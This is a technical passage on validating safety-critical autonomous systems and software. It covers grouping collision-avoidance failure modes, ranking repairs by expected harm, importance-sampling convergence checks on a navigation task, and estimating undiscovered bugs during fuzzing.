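The probability of a whole failure mode avoids all four problems. It is a sum over all the encounters in the mode, so it accounts for the size of the region and can combine encounters of different lengths. It also stays the same when the units change. A tester has to define the modes before calculating it.

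### Describing failure modes in readable rules

Grouping NMACs by hand is practical for 18 of them but not for thousands. In his thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), Corso points out that sampling-based methods provide examples of failures without a general description of them. Several methods now produce such descriptions in the form of logical rules that people can read.

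Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, used a decision tree to sort encounters. Each branch asks a yes-or-no question about how quantities change over time, such as whether an advisory was active at some point while the pilot was responding. At each branch, an evolutionary search tries many questions and keeps the one with the lowest score:

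score = w₁ × impurity + w₂ × length of the rule

Impurity is low when the encounters on each side of the branch are nearly all NMACs or nearly all safe. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much accuracy the tester will give up for a shorter rule.

The data came from stress tests of another ACAS X prototype and contained 10,000 encounters, of which 863 were NMACs. A tree with four levels of questions divided the encounters into 16 groups, six of which were NMAC groups. In one NMAC group, the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's response delay, a pattern that also appeared when the researchers grouped NMACs by hand in 2018. In another, one aircraft accelerated towards the other about five seconds before the NMAC. The researchers think it unlikely that any reasonable system could prevent NMACs of this second kind, so a developer might decide not to fix this failure mode even if it ranked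 highly.

The trees classified about 96% of test encounters correctly, but calling every encounter safe would be right 91% of the time. An ordinary decision tree, which can't test for patterns over time, reached 94%.

The group with the sudden acceleration contained only two encounters, possibly because the scoring formula adds the impurities of the two sides without considering how many encounters each contains. A question that separates two NMACs from all other encounters has a total impurity of 0.16. A question that puts 500 NMACs and 500 safe encounters on one side isolates more than half of all NMACs in a tenth of the data, but its total impurity is worse, at 0.58. Weighting each side by its size would reverse this order.

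Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for rules that produce failures instead of sorting failures already found. They tested a simulated self-driving car that turns left across the path of an oncoming car. They found that, from one starting position, a collision almost always follows if the oncoming car switches on its turn signal in the first time step but drives straight. The self-driving car predicts that the other car will turn, so it pulls out in front of it.

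A rule like this makes it easy to estimate the probability of a mode:

probability of the mode = probability that the rule applies × failure rate when it applies

The model gives the turn signal a probability of 0.001 at each step, and 99.4% of the runs that follow the rule end in a collision. The mode therefore has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 from this starting position. From another starting position, the rule requires the oncoming car to accelerate hard in two successive steps, each with a probability of 0.001. Of the runs that follow this rule, 96.8% fail, so this mode has a probability of about 1 in 1 million. The two failure rates are nearly equal, but the turn-signal mode is about 1,000 times as probable from its starting position as the acceleration mode is from its own.

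The calculation doesn't work for rules that require exact values, because a continuous probability model gives any exact value a probability of zero. In a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, the rule fixed the pedestrian's acceleration at exact values, so its probability was zero even though every run that followed it ended in a collision. A tester would have to widen the rule to a range of accelerations and measure the failure rate again.

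### From failure modes to an order of repair

Once testers have grouped the failures, they can estimate how often each mode occurs and how much harm it causes:

expected harm = probability of the mode × average severity of its failures

If a search found the failures, importance weights can correct for how it selected them. Each failure should belong to only one mode, so that an NMAC with both a fast turn and an altitude crossing isn't counted twice.

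Severity matters because not every NMAC would become a collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate of fewer than one in ten. Adaptive stress testing gives every NMAC the same reward bonus, however close the aircraft came, so the developer has to account for severity afterwards.

This table shows four invented failure modes of a collision-avoidance system, with each mode's rank in brackets. The last column shows the expected number of collisions after the developer fixes the mode with the greatest expected harm.

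| Failure mode | Highest log-density found | NMACs per 10 million encounters | Share of NMACs that become collisions | Expected collisions per 10 million encounters | Expected collisions after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast turn during a climb | −30 (1) | 5 (4) | 4% | 0.2 (4) | 0.2 (3) |
| Altitude crossing during the pilot's delay | −34 (2) | 40 (1) | 1% | 0.4 (3) | 1.2 (1) |
| Sudden climb or descent | −37 (3) | 20 (3) | 8% | 1.6 (1) | 0.16 (4) |
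| Conflicting messages among three aircraft | −41 (4) | 30 (2) | 3% | 0.9 (2) | 0.9 (2) |

A developer who ranked single failures by density would start with the fast turn. It has the most likely individual failure but the fewest NMACs, because only a narrow range of turns and climbs leads to one. Altitude crossings produce eight times as many NMACs as the fast turn, so they rank first by probability. But most of these aircraft pass without colliding. Sudden climbs and descents cause four times as many expected collisions as altitude crossings, so they rank first once severity is included.

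The ranking is only as reliable as the probability estimates. If each mode's probability could be wrong by a factor of two, the developer couldn't be sure that sudden manoeuvres cause more collisions than conflicting messages. More tests of these two modes would help, but testing the fast turn further would be unlikely to change what the developer repairs first. The time each repair takes also matters. If correcting the messages took a week and preventing the sudden manoeuvres took a year, the developer could reasonably correct the messages first.

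### Testing again after a repair

Suppose the developer makes the system alert earlier, which gives pilots more time to respond to sudden manoeuvres and reduces the resulting NMACs from 20 to 2 per 10 million encounters. But some pilots now receive an advisory just before the aircraft cross in altitude, and NMACs from altitude crossings rise from 40 to 120. The expected number of collisions still falls from 3.1 to about 2.5, so the repair is worthwhile. Altitude crossings are now the most harmful mode, although conflicting messages were next in the earlier ranking.

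Replaying the old failures would not have revealed this, because the additional altitude crossings come from encounters that used to be safe. The developer needs a new search and new estimates for all the failure modes. Differential stress testing of the repaired system, with the previous version as the baseline, is useful here because it searches for encounters that the repair made worse.

ACAS X went through a 15-month cycle in which developers alternated between evaluating and adjusting the system. Katz and colleagues identify the resources needed to rerun validation after every change as a difficulty. Surrogate models can reduce the number of full evaluations. Corso's thesis proposes reusing information from searches on earlier versions of a system, which can reduce the number of tests that a new version needs.

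Operational data can then correct the estimates. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it broadcasts information about the advisory and the other aircraft. Regulators and researchers already collect this data to look for problems. They could also use the data to check how often pilots turn, climb or cross in altitude just before an advisory, and update the probability of each failure mode if the encounter model was wrong.

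## A rare failure in a simulated navigation task: when an estimate has converged

A developer who orders repairs by estimated probability needs to know whether the estimates have converged. An estimate has converged when more tests would hardly change it and it is close to the true value. It can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The 2023 study by Moss and colleagues includes a navigation task, small enough to run 100,000 times, in which a guided search and plain random sampling both estimate the probability of the same rare failure.

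### The LightDark task

In LightDark, an agent moves along a line without knowing exactly where it is. At each step it can move up or down by one, or stop. A sensor reports its position with random errors, which are smaller near a light at position 10. The agent receives a reward of 100 for stopping within 1 of the origin and a penalty of 100 for stopping anywhere else. It may therefore do best to move away from the origin to get a more accurate reading near the light, then come back.

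The tester chooses only the starting position, x. In the operational model, p(x), x follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The sensor errors are random in every run, so the same starting position can pass once and fail the next time. Each starting position therefore has a chance of failure, f(x), instead of belonging to a fixed failure set. The failure probability is the average of f(x) over starting positions drawn from p(x).

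Moss and colleagues defined failure in two ways, one common and one rare:

| A run fails if the agent | Plain runs | Failure rate, plain sampling | Failure rate, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops away from the origin | 5,000 | 15% | 41% |
| never stops | 100,000 | 0.041% | about 9% |

Guided sampling raised the rate of the rare failure about 220-fold. The possible increase is limited because the search controls the starting position but not the sensor errors. If 20% of runs from the worst starting position fail, no choice of starting positions can raise the failure rate above 20%.

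The 100,000 plain runs contain about 41 failures. The relative standard error is therefore about 1/√41, or 16%, and the exact 95% interval for the failure probability runs from about 0.029% to 0.056%. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 244,000 runs at this failure rate.

Moss and colleagues report that the guided estimate was stable and, with fewer runs, varied less than the estimate from plain sampling. They compare it with the plain estimate of 0.00041, which is itself uncertain, so a guided estimate of 0.0005 could be closer to the true value than the plain estimate is.

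### Correcting for how the tester chose the inputs

Importance sampling turns guided tests into an estimate of the failure probability. It starts from the definition and multiplies and divides by the proposal density q(x):

failure probability = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx = ∫ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) dx

The second form is an average over inputs drawn from q, with each result multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The tester can estimate this average from n tests:

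estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. The estimate is correct on average if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

In a simplified LightDark, 1% of starting positions might be bad, with 4% of runs from them failing, while runs from the other 99% never fail. The failure probability is then 0.0004. A tester who starts half of 1,000 tests from bad positions gets about 20 failures, a failure rate of 2%. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 20 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0004. Plain sampling would take about 50,000 runs to produce 20 failures.

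For LightDark, Moss and colleagues use the self-normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

estimate = Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so this version works even if the tester knows p or q only up to a constant. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of tests grows.

The best tests to run depend on the denominator. For a system with fixed verdicts, the ideal proposal for the first formula draws only failures, in proportion to their operational density. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single test would give the exact answer. With the self-normalised formula, the same tests would give an estimate of 1, because the two sums are equal when every test fails. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, points out that the best self-normalised proposal puts half of its tests in the failure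 set. For rare failures, its relative standard error with n tests is about 2/√n, so reaching 10% takes at least 400 tests.

The weights also require a known q(x). In the runway study, two of the three selection rules always took the highest-scoring input, which leaves no density to divide by. For systems like LightDark, Moss and colleagues let these rules draw inputs at random in proportion to

score^(1/τ)

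where τ is a temperature. If one input scores twice as high as another, the rule favours it 2 to 1 at τ = 1 and 1,024 to 1 at τ = 0.1. The surrogate helps to choose the starting positions, but the estimate uses the verdicts of real runs.

The variance estimate for the self-normalised version is

variance = Σ w̄ᵢ² (yᵢ − estimate)²

where w̄ᵢ is the weight of test i divided by the sum of all the weights. In the simplified LightDark, the standard error comes to about 0.00009, or 23% of the estimate. Moss and colleagues use an interval of 2.58 standard errors either way, which has a nominal confidence of 99%. Here it would run from about 0.00016 to 0.00064. Because the tests in a guided search are not independent draws, the stated confidence is only approximate.

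### How many tests the weights are worth

Ten tests with very unequal weights can contain little more information than one. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted tests:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If one test has a weight of 91 and nine have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 8,290. The effective sample size is 10,000/8,290, or about 1.2. The self-normalised estimate depends almost entirely on the heavy test, since it is at least 0.91 if that test fails and at most 0.09 if it passes.

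Owen shows this happening in a simulated software project with ten tasks of random length. The project takes about 18 days on average, and he wants the probability that it takes more than 70. His first proposal made every task four times as long on average. In 10,000 runs, the effective sample size was 4.9, and a single run had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, he estimated the probability as 0.000032, with a standard error of about 1%.

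The second attempt had an effective sample size of only about 7,470, but its variance was about 1,200 times lower than that of plain sampling, making it as precise as roughly 240 million plain runs. The effective sample size did not reflect this precision because its derivation assumes that a run's weight is unrelated to whether the run fails. A good proposal is designed to draw failures far more often than they occur in use, which gives them small weights.

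For a rare failure, the effective sample size is therefore more useful when calculated over the failing tests alone. In the simplified LightDark, all 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of 510, which makes the run look worse than plain sampling. The 20 failures have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 20. This gives a relative standard error of 1/√20, or 22%, which is close to the 23% from the variance formula.

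### Checks for convergence

A tester can run several checks without knowing the true failure probability:

| Check | Warning sign | Problem it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Running estimate | It drifts or jumps as tests are added | Too few tests, or an occasional test with a huge weight |
| Interval width | The interval is wide compared with the estimate | Too few failures, or failures with very unequal weights |
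| Effective sample size | It is small, especially among the failures | A handful of tests decides the result |
| Largest weight | One test has a large share of the total | A single test decides the result |
| Independent seeds | Estimates differ by more than their intervals allow | The result depends on where the search happened to go |

A flat running estimate is, on its own, weak evidence of convergence. After 10,000 tests, another 100 make up only 1% of the average, so the estimate flattens even if the search is still discovering things. Coverage growth slows for a similar reason. Plotting the estimate against the logarithm of the number of tests helps, because each doubling of the tests then takes up the same width.

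Different seeds are useful only if they make the searches differ. Five runs that start from the same proposal and move towards the same failures can produce similar estimates because they all miss the same other failures. A tester can reduce this risk by starting each run in a different part of the input space.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proposed the largest-weight check in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. They prefer this check to the estimated variance because a sample that has missed the heavily weighted inputs also underestimates the variance.

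Their example draws sequences of 100 fair-coin tosses to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The weights are large for sequences with about 70 heads or more, but there is a 96% chance that 1,000 draws include no sequence with 70 or more heads. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of up to a million draws, which suggested that the estimate had converged when comparison with the known true answer showed that it had not.

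Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the variance check will probably pass, however hard the problem is. Their upper bound on that sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle, but a tester can't use it to predict when the check will go wrong. They haven't proved the same for self-normalised versions, including the one Moss and colleagues use, but suspect that these may have the same problem.

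### When every check passes and the answer is wrong

Suppose a system has two failure modes with probabilities 0.003 and 0.002, so its true failure probability is 0.005. A search finds the first mode, and the tester settles on a proposal that draws half its tests from that mode and half from inputs that pass, so it never draws from the second mode.

About 5,000 of the 10,000 tests fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.003/0.5 = 0.006, and the self-normalised estimate settles at 0.003. Its standard error is about 2% of the estimate, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.0029 to 0.0031. The effective sample size is about 5,000, both overall and among the failures, and no test has more than 0.02% of the total weight. Repeating the run with new seeds gives the same estimate. But the estimate is 40% too low, more than 30 standard errors below the true value.

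These checks use only tests from the proposal, so they measure how well the tester has estimated the failure probability in the part of the input space that the proposal reaches. More tests from the same proposal would only narrow the interval around an incorrect estimate.

Giving the second mode a tiny chance of being sampled isn't enough to fix this. If the proposal draws from it once in 100,000 tests, the unnormalised estimate becomes correct on average, but 90% of runs with 10,000 tests never reach the second mode and give an estimate of 0.003. In most of the others, one failure with a weight of 200 raises the estimate to about 0.023, almost five times the true value. Five independent runs would all miss the second mode 61% of the time, and their agreement would seem to confirm the wrong estimate.

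Owen demonstrates the same error with the cross-entropy method. Two independent numbers follow standard bell curves, and a failure occurs if either exceeds 6, so there are two equally likely failure regions. Over ten rounds of 1,000 tests, the method's single bell curve moves toward one region, and the estimate is about half the true value. When failure requires both numbers to exceed 6, there is only one region and the method works.

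Checking the average weight can also reveal a large omission, because the weights should average 1 if the proposal covers the whole operational model. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own largest-weight check in which half of the target probability sits on a single point that the proposal almost never draws. The observed weights are then all equal, so the largest is a tiny share of the total, but their average is 0.5. The self-normalised estimate doesn't show this low average because its formula divides by the sum of the weights.

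Missing a rare failure mode lowers the average weight too little to be a useful warning. In the example with two modes, the missing probability of 0.002 lowers the expected average weight from 1 to 0.998. With 10,000 tests, chance alone moves the average by about 0.01. The tester would need about a million tests for the shortfall to reach two standard errors, and plain sampling with that many tests would find about 2,000 failures in the second mode.

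### How many tests a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also estimate how many tests importance sampling needs. For a rare failure, the required number is roughly e^L, where

L = average over operational failures of log[ p(x) / (P_fail · q(x)) ]

and P_fail is the failure probability. The ratio compares an input's density among the failures that would occur in operation with its density in the proposal. L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, a standard measure of how badly one stands in for the other.

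With plain sampling, q equals p and the ratio is 1/P_fail for every failure. The formula then gives about 2,400 tests for the rare LightDark failure, which is enough to expect one failure. An estimate starts to become possible at around this number of tests, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100 times as many.

The average can be misleading when failure modes differ greatly. Suppose again that the proposal draws from the second mode once in 100,000 tests. The ratio is 1.2 for failures in the first mode and 40,000 for failures in the second. e^L is then only about 77, but 77 tests would almost certainly miss the second mode. The full theorem includes a term for how much the logarithms vary, which is large here.

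*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition. It considers a series of problems that may get harder, as failures become rarer or inputs more numerous. The estimate converges if and only if the ratio for a randomly chosen operational failure becomes negligible compared with the number of tests. In the example, 40% of operational failures have a ratio of 40,000, so 10,000 tests are far too few.

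They also show that the number of failures found is not enough to tell whether an estimate has converged. With plain sampling, the estimate converges if the expected number of failures keeps growing, but with importance sampling it may not, because all the failures can come from the part of the failure set that the proposal favours. In the earlier example, the sampler could find 5,000 failures and still miss the second mode.

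None of these results provides a practical stopping rule. Calculating the ratio for every operational failure requires knowing the failures the tester is trying to find. The guaranteed error bounds are also very loose. Owen calculates that the general theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis guarantees a good estimate with 95% confidence only if the number of samples is at least 6.55 trillion times the exponential of the divergence.

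### Errors in the surrogate

The intervals discussed so far account for chance variation between tests but not for errors in the surrogate model. Those errors matter little in LightDark, where the surrogate only guides the search. They matter more for the runway detector, because its estimate came entirely from the surrogate's predictions.

A tester could draw a million inputs from the operational model and run the runway surrogate on each. The relative standard error would be about 1.3%. But the real detector would not have run on any of the new inputs, so this precision applies only to the surrogate.

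To check for missed failures, the tester can draw new inputs from the operational model, keep those the surrogate predicts will pass, and run the real system on them. If 1,000 such tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the probability of missed failures is about 0.3%. That is more than half of the detector's estimated failure probability of 0.58%, so even 1,000 more tests would leave considerable doubt. False alarms are easier to measure, because the tester can draw inputs directly from the predicted failures and count how many pass.

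### Mixing in plain samples

The simplest protection is to draw some of the tests from the operational model. Owen credits Hesterberg with this method, the defensive mixture. If a share α of the tests comes from p and the rest from a guided proposal q, the weight is

w(x) = p(x) / [α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)] ≤ 1/α

When α is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so no single failure can move the estimate as far as the failure with a weight of 200 did.

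Plain samples also reach failure modes that the search has missed. In the example with two modes, 1,000 plain tests out of 10,000 would produce an average of two failures in the second mode, with a 14% chance of missing it. If half of the tests were plain, the average would be 10 failures and the chance of missing the mode about 1 in 20,000. Once a failure appears outside the known mode, the developer can also aim further tests near it.

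The mixture can be less efficient than a guided proposal that was already very good, though Owen gives a bound showing that it is never much worse than plain sampling with the same number of plain tests. The tester accepts the possible loss of efficiency because nothing in the run shows that the guided proposal has reached every mode.

Bounded weights also help when the search has found the right region. A common way to build a proposal is to fit a bell curve to the failures. If a system fails when a standard normal input exceeds 3, the best-fitting curve has a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27. This curve falls off much faster than the operational model, so the weight rises from about 0.005 for a failure at 3 to about 1,200 for one at 5. The estimate has infinite variance, even though failures near 5 contribute almost nothing to the failure probability.

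Beh and colleagues analyse failure regions of this kind. The fitted curve needs far fewer tests than plain sampling before its estimate starts to converge. They conjecture, without proof, that plain sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough tests to work. But for very rare failures, few testers could run enough plain tests to benefit.

### Covering several failure modes

A tester who knows of several failure modes can give each one its own part of the proposal. Owen mentions an electricity grid with about 5,000 ways to fail and a bridge with several. Such a proposal covers only the known modes, so it works best alongside a defensive share of plain tests.

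To weight each test, Owen recommends dividing p(x) by the density of the whole mixture rather than the density of the part that produced the test. This lowers the variance and, with self-normalised weights, can also prevent a systematic error.

The error could come from the selection rules in Bayesian safety validation. Moss and colleagues weight each test by the density of the rule that chose it, and the third rule normally draws only predicted failures. Its tests can therefore add their full share of failure probability to the numerator while adding almost nothing to the denominator. If the other two rules cover the whole input space, the estimate would be about 1.5 times too high. This may not have happened in LightDark, because the third rule draws from the whole range when the surrogate predicts no failures. The surrogate is likely to predict none if no starting position fails in half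 of its runs. Basing the weights on the mixture of all three rules would remove the problem in either case.

Newer methods try to learn a proposal that covers several modes. Delecki and colleagues, who trained the diffusion model on the moon lander, also used a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. Their method first trains on ordinary disturbances. In each round, it generates new ones, measures how close each came to failure and tightens the target, usually so that only the closest half meet it. It then retrains on all samples so far that meet the target. Keeping the old samples should make the method less likely to lose a mode. Like the cross-entropy method, it needs a measure of how close each run came to failure.

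*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) also estimates the failure probability. Its proposal distribution chooses a disturbance at each time step based on the system's current state. On a pendulum, it learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so a single rule produced falls on both sides. All 200 plain samples shown for comparison were safe. On four test problems, the method gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

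The training minimises the same divergence that Chatterjee and Diaconis use. This divergence averages over failures as they would occur in operation, so the penalty becomes very large if the proposal almost never draws some of them. But in practice the algorithm has to approximate this average with samples from its own proposal, so a failure mode it has never sampled adds no penalty.

Long runs make the weights harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is about 14,000, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Small differences between the proposal and the operational model can therefore leave a few runs with nearly all the weight.

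Separating the search from the estimate makes the intervals easier to trust. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a procedure from the company's own research in which testers find the region where failures are likely, aim tests at it, and then certify the failure probability statistically. If the tester fixes the proposal before the final tests, those tests are independent draws and the variance formula applies.

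Combining estimates from successive rounds of a search is riskier. The usual approach gives more weight to rounds with a lower estimated variance. But a round that happens to find few failures has a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so it gets more weight and pulls the combined estimate down. Owen suggests weighting round k by √k instead, which favours later rounds without relying on their estimated variances.

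A fixed proposal can still miss a failure mode, and only tests outside the known modes can bound the failure probability it missed. By the 3/N bound, showing that missed modes add less than a tenth to LightDark's failure probability of 0.00041 would take about 73,000 plain runs with no failure outside the known modes. That is almost a third of the 244,000 runs that plain sampling alone needs for 10% precision, so guided sampling raises the failure rate 220-fold but reduces the total number of runs by a much smaller factor.

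## Software fuzzing: estimating the failures not yet found

None of the convergence checks can reveal a failure mode that a search has never reached. Software testers face the same problem when they fuzz a program, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and recording which ones crash it or trigger another detectable error. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a campaign in which the fuzzer tested a JPEG decoder on 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without crashing it. A fuzzer can run forever, so testers have to decide when to stop.

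In practice, the decision to stop fuzzing often depends on one person's judgement. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable. The researcher running the fuzzer decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

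### What rare kinds reveal about unseen ones

*STADS* treats testing like a survey of insects in a rainforest. Ecologists catch some insects, identify their species and estimate how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and the program's behaviour on that input is its species. A species could be a path through the code, in which case each input belongs to exactly one. It could also be a single statement in the code, in which case an input belongs to one species for each statement it executes.

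Common kinds are little help in estimating what is missing, because almost any survey would have found them. Kinds that appeared only once help more. If a long run still contains many of them, there are probably others that happened not to appear.

Suppose a fuzzer draws 10,000 inputs independently, each belonging to one kind. Because the draws are independent, any of these inputs could equally well have come last. The last input shows something new only if no other input in the run belongs to its kind, which is true of exactly those inputs whose kind appears once. If 12 kinds appear once, the chance that the last input was new is therefore 12 in 10,000. The chance for the next input, called the discovery probability, is almost the same:

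discovery probability ≈ f₁/n = 12/10,000 = 0.0012

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs. This formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes. The tester can expect to run about 830 more inputs before seeing a new kind.

The ecologist Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of kinds instead. It also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the run found 40 kinds in all, 6 of them twice, then

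total kinds ≈ 40 + f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 144/12 = 52

This follows from assuming that the rare kinds are all equally rare and that each appears λ times on average in a run of this length. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. In the example, half as many kinds appeared twice as appeared once, so λ is 1 and about as many kinds are unseen as were seen once.

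The run has therefore found about 77% of the kinds, even though only 0.12% of new inputs would show a new one. Each missing kind has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 per input. Under the same assumptions, doubling the length of the run would reveal about 8 of the 12 missing kinds.

If some kinds of behaviour are far rarer than others, Chao's formula gives only a lower bound. Suppose the program has another 1,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in a billion. There is a 99% chance that none of them appears in 10,000 inputs, so the estimate stays at 52 when the true total is 1,052. The discovery probability hardly changes, because these kinds together account for one input in a million. A tester can therefore estimate accurately how often new behaviour will appear while greatly underestimating how many kinds there are.

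### When the estimate covers a new vulnerability

Most new paths are harmless, so the chance of finding a new kind should be higher than the chance of finding a new vulnerability, provided every new vulnerability counts as a new kind. This condition can fail. For example, a program might crash when a certain number in the file is zero, on a path that thousands of harmless inputs have already taken. If a kind is just a path, the crash belongs to a known kind and the discovery probability doesn't include it.

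Böhme therefore defines a kind of input by both its path through the program and whether it causes a crash. As long as nothing has crashed, every crashing kind is unseen, so the chance of a crash can't exceed the chance of an unseen kind. The tester also needs an oracle that detects the vulnerability. A tool that detects memory errors will miss an input that gives an attacker administrator rights without causing a memory error, so the bound doesn't apply to such attacks.

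The bound applies to the true discovery probability, and the estimate can be lower than that. If every kind has appeared at least twice, the formula gives zero, although a rare crash may remain. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) avoids this by always counting at least one kind as seen once.

The 3/N bound usually gives a tighter limit on the probability of a crash than the discovery probability does. After 10,000 independent inputs without a crash, it puts the crash probability below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, a quarter of the estimated discovery probability. In *STADS*, Böhme argues that using the kinds of behaviour seen gives a more accurate estimate of the remaining risk than older formulas that use only the number of passes, but f₁/n is larger than 3/n whenever more than three kinds have been seen once. The discovery probability is more useful for judging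 how much behaviour remains untested. It can also estimate the chance of a new kind of failure after other failures have occurred, when the 3/N bound no longer applies.

### Estimates from running campaigns

Böhme added the estimates to AFL, a widely used fuzzer, and followed the JPEG campaign for a week. AFL already displayed the time since it last found a new path, which gives a crude estimate of the discovery probability. This estimate could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. Its median over the last 11 discoveries still varied by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The Good-Turing estimate fell smoothly, from about 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24.

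Chao's estimator was less reliable. After 24 hours, AFL had found about 5,100 paths, 95 of them once and 42 twice, from which the estimator gives a total of about 5,200. Böhme's display showed an estimate that 98% of paths had been found, with a suggestion to stop. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, so at least 300 had still been missing at 24 hours, rather than the estimated 100.

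He then ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. Dividing the average number of paths found by the average estimated share gives these approximate totals:

| Program | Paths found after 6 hours | Estimated total after 6 hours | Paths found after 100 hours | Estimated total after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,650 | 2,665 | 2,670 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,340 | 2,623 | 2,630 |
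| openssl | 1,041 | 1,210 | 1,444 | 1,630 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 | 11,600 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 | 2,580 |
| wireshark | 427 | 440 | 456 | 460 |

For four of the six programs, AFL eventually found more paths than the total estimated at six hours. It also exceeded the estimate for libxml2 when Böhme extended that program's campaigns to 800 hours, finding an average of 10,846 paths. For ffmpeg, the early estimate was about 30% too high.

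Nobody knows the true number of paths in each program, so Böhme measured the error in the estimated total against each campaign's own estimate at 100 hours. He reports that this error shrank towards zero in every program, but an estimate made at 95 hours is bound to look accurate by this standard. The Good-Turing estimates for one program were similar across its ten campaigns, but the campaigns all started from the same files, so this agreement is weak evidence.

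### When the fuzzer learns from its results

The main objection to these estimates is that they assume a fixed chance of drawing each kind, whereas in most modern fuzzers that chance changes. When AFL finds an input that reaches new code, it keeps the input as a seed and makes further inputs by changing parts of it. Similar behaviour then becomes more likely. For example, a program may reject every file that doesn't begin with a particular number. Once the fuzzer finds that number, it can reach a large part of the code.

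The kinds seen before such a jump contain little information about what follows. Ten minutes into the JPEG campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Jumps can also come late. In one of the ten libjpeg-turbo campaigns, the number of paths levelled off at about 2,000, and the campaign would have looked finished until the number rose to 2,500 after some 65 hours.

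Böhme replied in 2018 that the bias fades, because the longer a campaign runs, the less often the fuzzer adds seeds, and between additions it draws from a fixed distribution. That is a good argument about very long campaigns, but a tester can't tell from a curve that has leveled off whether another jump is coming.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, gave the first probabilistic analysis of this bias and two kinds of corrected estimator. One kind uses only the inputs generated since a recent seed was added. The other, called Mean Local, makes a separate Good-Turing estimate for each seed and averages them according to how often the fuzzer will choose each seed:

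discovery probability ≈ Σ (chance of choosing the seed) × (kinds seen once from that seed) / (inputs made from that seed)

Suppose an old seed has produced 10,000 inputs and 2 kinds seen once, while a new seed has produced 100 inputs and 20 kinds seen once. If the fuzzer now chooses each seed half the time, the corrected estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.1. Pooling all the inputs gives only 22/10,100, or about 0.002, because almost all of them came from the old seed. In the 2021 experiments, Mean Local performed best, while the estimator based on recent inputs was sometimes too low. Neither accounts for seeds the fuzzer has not yet found.

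### One input that reveals many kinds

Lee and Böhme examine an error in the opposite direction. When kinds are pieces of code, a single input can reveal hundreds of them. The Good-Turing formula then estimates the expected number of new pieces per input, which can be far greater than the chance of finding anything new. In their example, the 100th input enters a long, rarely used branch and raises the number of pieces seen once from 4 to 1,021. The formula gives 1,021/100, or about 10, which is too large to be a probability.

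Their remedy is to count inputs instead of pieces of code:

discovery probability ≈ (inputs containing at least one piece of code seen only once) / n

In the illustration, three inputs qualify, so the estimate is 0.03.

To check the estimates without knowing the true probability, the researchers doubled the length of each run and counted how many of the additional inputs reached new code. In a 24-hour run on Freetype2, a font-drawing program, 425 pieces of code were each reached by only one input, and there were 59 such inputs. The Good-Turing formula predicted 425 discoveries in the second half of the test, and the corrected formula predicted 59. The actual number was 58. Across eight programs, the corrected estimate had a median error one-fifth that of Good-Turing. A tester who stopped at a chosen discovery probability would also have wasted about one-seventh as much time with the corrected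 estimate as with Good-Turing.

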